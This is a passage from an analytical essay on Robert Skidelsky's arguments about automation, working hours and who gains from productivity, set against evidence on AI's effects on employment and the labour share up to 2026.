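Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between 2023 and 2033, so it is too early to assess their estimate fully. But their method also ranks occupations by risk, and researchers can check that ranking sooner. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, followed employment in 21 OECD countries from 2012 to 2019, using later risk scores that also drew on the Oxford labels. Employment grew by 18 per cent in low-risk occupations and by 6 per cent in high-risk ones. Total employment rose in every country, and growth was no lower in those that had faced more risk in 2012.

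The English figures support the same conclusion. Between 2011 and 2017, the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell from 8.1 to 7.4 per cent, while the total number of jobs rose. The ONS could not say exactly why, but suggested that some jobs had already been automated, for example at supermarket checkouts. The risk scores therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow slowly, but they were a poor guide to whether there would be too little work overall, which is what Skidelsky wanted to know.

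Frey and Osborne's view of the bottlenecks to automation has proved less accurate. In 2013 they thought that truck driving would soon be automated and that very creative occupations were safe for decades. They also noted that no chatbot could yet pass for a person in a text conversation. Within ten years, software that writes and draws had reached far more workplaces than driverless trucks had. In their 2024 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they accepted that AI could now handle much remote social interaction, but argued that meeting in person would be harder to replace. They also expected AI to let less skilled people do work that used to take expertise, so that many workers would face more competition instead of losing their jobs.

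### Employment since ChatGPT

The strongest early sign of job losses from generative AI came from American payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI and compared age groups within them. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable or grew. The losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, with little sign of a fall where they use it as an aid.

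The 13 per cent is a relative decline, so it reflects growth in the less exposed jobs as well as losses in the exposed ones. The estimate also controls for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a fall in sales or higher interest rates. But exposure is a score for an occupation, as it was in 2013, and the payroll records do not show whether an employer had adopted AI. If firms hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then stopped, that would produce some of the same pattern. The study found similar results after excluding technology firms, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

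Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers about their use of AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The study compared similar workers who differed in whether they had taken up chatbots or whether their employers encouraged it. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations by 2024, and its estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

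The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Danish comparison is cleaner, but its main results concern people who already had jobs, and older American workers had not lost ground either. Because it relies on comparing employers, it misses graduates whom nobody hires. The Danish records also stop in 2024, when most people were using a chatbot in a separate window, which IPPR would call the first wave, so they cannot rule out larger effects once firms have built AI into their systems.

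British evidence also points to an effect on hiring, though less firmly. A new government unit published its first assessment in January 2026. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a Lords exchange on 13 April, the unit had found hiring falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but could not tell whether AI was responsible. In a survey for IPPR, one worker in 25 said they had already lost a job because of AI, though people who have been laid off may not know the reason.

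If AI were gradually reducing office work because employers left vacancies unfilled, we would expect hiring to slow. Most people who already have jobs would keep them, but people looking for their first job would have more trouble finding one, and many of them would never appear in a count of layoffs.

American payroll records show a relative fall in young people's employment in one set of occupations, and Danish payroll records show no significant effect from AI on hours or pay. This is not yet technological unemployment on the scale Skidelsky feared. The relative fall does not show whether those young people found work elsewhere, or what it paid them.

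## Pay, hours and ownership: who gets the gains

Even if everyone keeps a job, somebody has to get the extra output that machines make possible. In his 2019 report on working hours, Skidelsky used a thought experiment by the philosopher Bertrand Russell to explore this. The workers in a pin factory work eight hours a day and make all the pins the world needs. Then an invention lets them make twice as many. In a simple world, everyone would then work four hours for the same pay. Skidelsky pointed out that the owner could instead dismiss half the workers.

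Suppose the factory has 100 workers, who each earn £80 a day. If the owner halves their hours at full pay, wages still cost £8,000 a day and the workers get the whole gain as free time. If the owner dismisses 50 of them, wages cost £4,000 and the owner keeps the other £4,000. An owner who halved hours at full pay would struggle to compete, because a rival who dismissed half his staff could sell pins for less. Cutting hours is therefore easier across a whole industry than in one firm.

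Skidelsky's report gives one example of automation leading to shorter hours and another of it leading to job losses. Simply Business, a call centre in Northampton, needed to make fewer calls because of email and better data analysis, and announced a four-day week with no loss of pay for up to 250 staff. Automation at the online retailer Shop Direct led to redundancies.

Skidelsky thought that who gains from automation depended mostly on bargaining power. Employers own the machines, so they decide how fast to automate and how much free time workers get as a result. Workers can resist if they have a strong union, or if other jobs are plentiful enough that dismissal is not much of a threat. People whose skills are hard to automate can also ask for more, which might put a small group of skilled professionals between the rich owners and the poor majority.

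A third group, the people who buy pins, might also gain. The free-market Adam Smith Institute's *The simple answer to Skidelsky's question* argues that competition will lower the price, so people benefit as consumers without help from unions or governments. It cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that consumers receive about 97 per cent of the benefits of innovation.

Cheaper goods have certainly made most people richer, but that only partly answers the question of who gains from automation. If pins take up 1 per cent of a household's spending and their price halves, its cost of living falls by half a per cent, which does little to compensate a pin maker who has lost his job. Owners buy things too, so lower prices raise the purchasing power of profits as well as wages. Workers' living standards could therefore rise, as the Institute expects, while most of the gain goes to others,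 as Skidelsky expects.

### Why British hours stopped falling

Skidelsky's main evidence was the British working week. Full-time employees usually worked 42.5 hours a week in 2018, and almost all of the fall in hours since the nineteenth century came before 1980. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank he cited, calculated that the full-time week would have been about 34 hours by 2019 if the post-war trend had continued.

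Slow productivity growth cannot explain the first decades of the stall. By the report's figures, productivity rose by 2.3 per cent a year between 1979 and 2007, or almost 90 per cent in total, yet British workers' hours stayed about the same. In *How to work less*, an article written just after the report came out, Skidelsky said that productivity growth does not cause hours to fall but "enables them to fall".

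Skidelsky thought unions and full employment had turned higher productivity into free time. Unemployment averaged under 2 per cent between 1945 and 1975, and unions won higher pay and shorter hours together. From the 1980s, governments gave up their commitment to full employment, and changes in the law and the economy weakened the unions. By 2016 collective agreements covered only 16 per cent of private-sector workers. In Germany, where unions still bargained for whole industries, hours kept falling until about 1995. But Skidelsky acknowledged that German productivity had also grown faster since the 1960s, so bargaining was not the only difference.

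Skidelsky's argument makes the measurements seem more secure than they are. His chart of weekly hours uses one series up to 1973 and another from 1983, so the definition changes at about the same time as the trend. The later series records usual hours and ignores leave, so it would not show longer holidays. He added that a separate series of annual hours shows the same trend, so the change of definition probably does not fully explain the change in trend.

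Skidelsky's report opens by saying that British full-time employees worked longer hours than those in any other EU country except Greece and Austria. The Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market think tank, pointed out in *The Skidelsky Report* that people in Australia, Japan and the United States work longer, and that the figures rely on workers' own reports of things like unpaid overtime. Skidelsky's report also says that when part-time workers are included, the British week drops to 36.6 hours, shorter than in 22 other EU countries. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, though Skidelsky called it secondary to the stall.

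The objection to self-reported hours turned out to matter. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explained that Britain's Office for National Statistics had increasingly overestimated hours because it relied on asking people how long they had worked. With better data, productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 was 1.3 per cent a year instead of 0.7. Since the output figures are the same, hours in 2019 must have been about 6 per cent lower, relative to 2009, than the old series implied, or about two hours in a 36-hour week. Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) reports that output per hour grew twice as fast between 2007 and 2019 as economists had thought. Some of the recent stall was therefore a measurement error. The new series starts in 1997, so it does not affect what Skidelsky said about the 1980s.

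Hours have also fallen since he wrote. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that British output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level, while output per worker was only 5.6 per cent higher. The average worker must therefore be working about 3 per cent fewer hours, so roughly a third of the productivity gain has gone into shorter hours. Some of this reduction may be unwelcome, since sickness or a shortage of full-time jobs would also lower average hours. Output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the latest year alone.

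Skidelsky blamed Britain's long hours and low pay on the loss of manufacturing, weak investment, the growth of low-productivity jobs in shops and hospitality, and the decline of the unions. He did not blame machines, because Britain had few robots in 2019. His evidence is therefore about how Britain shared productivity gains of every kind. It supports his view that these gains are not shared automatically, but it does not show that automation makes the sharing worse.

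### Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Keynes was roughly right about growth. Skidelsky wrote in 2025 that living standards in rich countries were four or five times higher than in 1930, yet most people still worked far more than fifteen hours a week. He gave five reasons. Two of them, population growth and war, create new scarcity, and Keynes had allowed for both. Keynes had ignored the other three: people want what others have, they get their sense of identity from their jobs, and the gains do not go to everyone.

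Most of Skidelsky's five reasons help explain why people work nearer forty hours than fifteen, but not why hours stopped falling around 1980. People envied their neighbours and valued their jobs in 1960 too, when hours were still falling. Skidelsky had made much the same point in his article on the hours report, where he thought it reasonable to assume that people had not become much greedier since 1980. Of the five, only the distribution of income and power had clearly changed around the time hours stopped falling.

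The IEA preferred a simpler explanation, that most British workers choose jobs with the hours they want. Some want long hours for the money, and over a million people have more than one job. Skidelsky cited a Trades Union Congress finding that eight in ten workers would like to work less, but people can say that in a survey without giving anything up. A German union agreement provided a better test by letting railway workers choose between more pay and more holiday. In 2017, 56 per cent chose six extra days off. That suggests many people would trade income for time if their employer let them, although a large minority would not. Skidelsky added that low-paid workers could not afford to give up the income.

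### The labour share

If employers had taken most of the gains since the 1980s, as Skidelsky claimed, the labour share should have fallen. In the United States it has, but later than his account implies. The Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that it held between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) dates the start of the decline to 2001. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was 52.8 per cent, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Skidelsky was therefore right that the share was stable for a long time and then fell, but the fall began about twenty years after the change in economic policy that he blamed.

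His British case is weaker. According to his own report, real wages had slowed "in line with" productivity since the 1970s. If pay and productivity slow together, the labour share should stay roughly level, which would mean that employers have not captured much of the gains. The revised hours do not change this, because they raise pay per hour and output per hour by the same proportion. Household incomes in Britain became much more unequal in the 1980s, but that could happen with a constant labour share, since a banker's salary and a cleaner's wage both count as pay.

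A measure covering the whole American economy has also reached a low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is worth about $330 billion a year.

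Workers' pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 120 while total pay grows from 60 to 66, workers earn 10 per cent more, but their share drops from 60 to 55 per cent. Something like this is happening in the United States, where profits have grown much faster than pay.

The fall in the labour share also does not show that AI is responsible, because most of it happened before there were chatbots. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a decline from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, and the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, lists globalisation and weaker unions as causes alongside automation, and a national total cannot separate their effects. AI could even lower the labour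 share without replacing anybody, if the companies that sell chips and computing power make very large profits. A larger fall in the firms that had automated most would be better evidence.

Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, and thought the distribution of the gains would depend on competition. The benefits would spread if many companies offered AI cheaply and small businesses could use it, but if a few companies dominated, their owners would take much of the return. IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he also mentioned workers' bargaining power and whether AI replaces people or helps them, factors close to those Skidelsky lists.

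### From shorter hours to wealth taxes

Skidelsky's remedies changed a good deal in seven years, especially on what to do about the technology.

| | How to share the gains | What to do about technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | Job guarantee; shorter hours, sector by sector | Encourage automation and negotiate its effects |
| 2024 interview | Basic income, funded by taxing the wealthy | Stop most investment in AI development |
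| 2025 essay | Replacement incomes, funded by wealth taxes | Slow the rate of job destruction |
| 2026 book and related article | Public investment, job guarantee, wealth taxation | Ask how much more growth a good life needs |

In 2019 Skidelsky rejected a national limit like France's 35-hour week, which exceptions and loopholes had made largely ineffective. He wanted the state to go first, with a 35-hour week for public employees within ten years and no loss of pay. Employers, unions and government would meet in new forums for each sector, starting with low-paid sectors such as retail. Listed companies would have to forecast how new machinery would affect jobs and hours.

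The most ambitious proposal was the job guarantee. Anyone who could not find work could take a public job at the national living wage or more. The dismissed pin makers would then have other work available, and their old employer could not use the fear of unemployment to hold down everyone else's pay.

The IEA called the guarantee "totally uncosted" and warned that such schemes often pay for work that would have happened anyway, or displace other jobs. The report does give weekly figures of about £300 for a full-time job at the living wage and £73.10 for unemployment benefit. On those numbers, employing all 1.29 million registered unemployed people would have cost roughly £15 billion a year more than paying them benefits, excluding supervision and materials. Skidelsky argued that the guarantee would largely pay for itself in a downturn by protecting tax revenue, but he did not say how much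 it would save.

In *How to work less*, his published reply, Skidelsky answered commentators who took his rejection of the French limit as opposition to shorter hours. He called this "completely wrong" and said the report was "passionately in favour" of people working less without losing pay, but that one rule could not suit every kind of work. The reply did not deal with the cost either.

By 2024 Skidelsky was proposing to pay people whether or not they worked. In *Robert Skidelsky on Keynes, AI, the future of work, and more*, he said governments should tax the wealthy enough to fund a universal basic income, so that everyone would have a right to the kind of "unearned" income that owners of capital already enjoy. Five years earlier, he had supported his job guarantee on the grounds that payment for work should replace payment for not working.

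A job guarantee needs useful work for people to do, and AGI might leave little of it. Skidelsky had already worried about "pretend" work in 2019. A basic income would still be possible if machines did everything, but it would not replace the sense of identity that he thought people got from their jobs.

### Restraining the technology and living off its gains

In the same 2024 interview, Skidelsky called for an end to all investment in AI development "except for specially sanctioned purposes", such as relieving suffering. In 2025 he wanted to slow job destruction and impose "swingeing wealth taxes" to pay for replacement incomes. These aims may conflict, because restricting automation could reduce the output needed to fund those incomes.

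A society that stopped innovating could still keep the machines it has. Skidelsky argued in 2023 that rich societies already produce more than enough for everyone to live comfortably. In the 2025 essay he wrote that innovation had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and that people should start enjoying its fruits. His position is consistent, but giving up growth would make it harder to afford a payment to everyone. Suppose Britain gave each of its 70 million people £10,000 a year. On Skidelsky's figure of about £30,000 of income per head, this would take a third of national income. If income per head grew by 2 per cent a year, the same payment would take only a sixth after 35 years. Without growth, it would still take a third.

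Restraint would also make it harder to shorten hours. To go from 42.5 hours to 35 without losing output, a country needs to produce 21 per cent more per hour. Over ten years that means growth of about 2 per cent a year, with nothing left over for higher pay. In 2019 Skidelsky expected much of the gain in the public sector to come from automating administrative work, and he wanted the most automated industries to help pay for care, where there is less to automate. Stopping AI development would remove one likely source of that money. It would also shrink the fortunes he wanted to tax, since much of the value of AI companies depends on what investors expect them to build.

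Skidelsky may have thought this worth the lost income. He also had non-economic reasons for restraint, and in 2025 he feared AI weapons more than unemployment. But he never said how much income people would have to give up, and he doubted that governments would agree to stop. Competition between companies and between countries made a slowdown very difficult, and he told his interviewer that humanity would have to suffer "a plague of locusts" first.

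His last book brought back the job guarantee, together with public investment and wealth taxation. Geoff Crocker (2026), in a review also titled *Keynes for our Times*, admired its account of Keynes but found only "thin arguments which peter out" in support of these policies. The criticism also applies to *Keynes for Our Times* (Skidelsky, 2026), an article drawn from the book and published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine after his death. It makes a general case for public investment, but its call to "disgorge hoarded wealth" leads to a plan for a new international reserve currency, and it proposes no tax on the people who own the machines.
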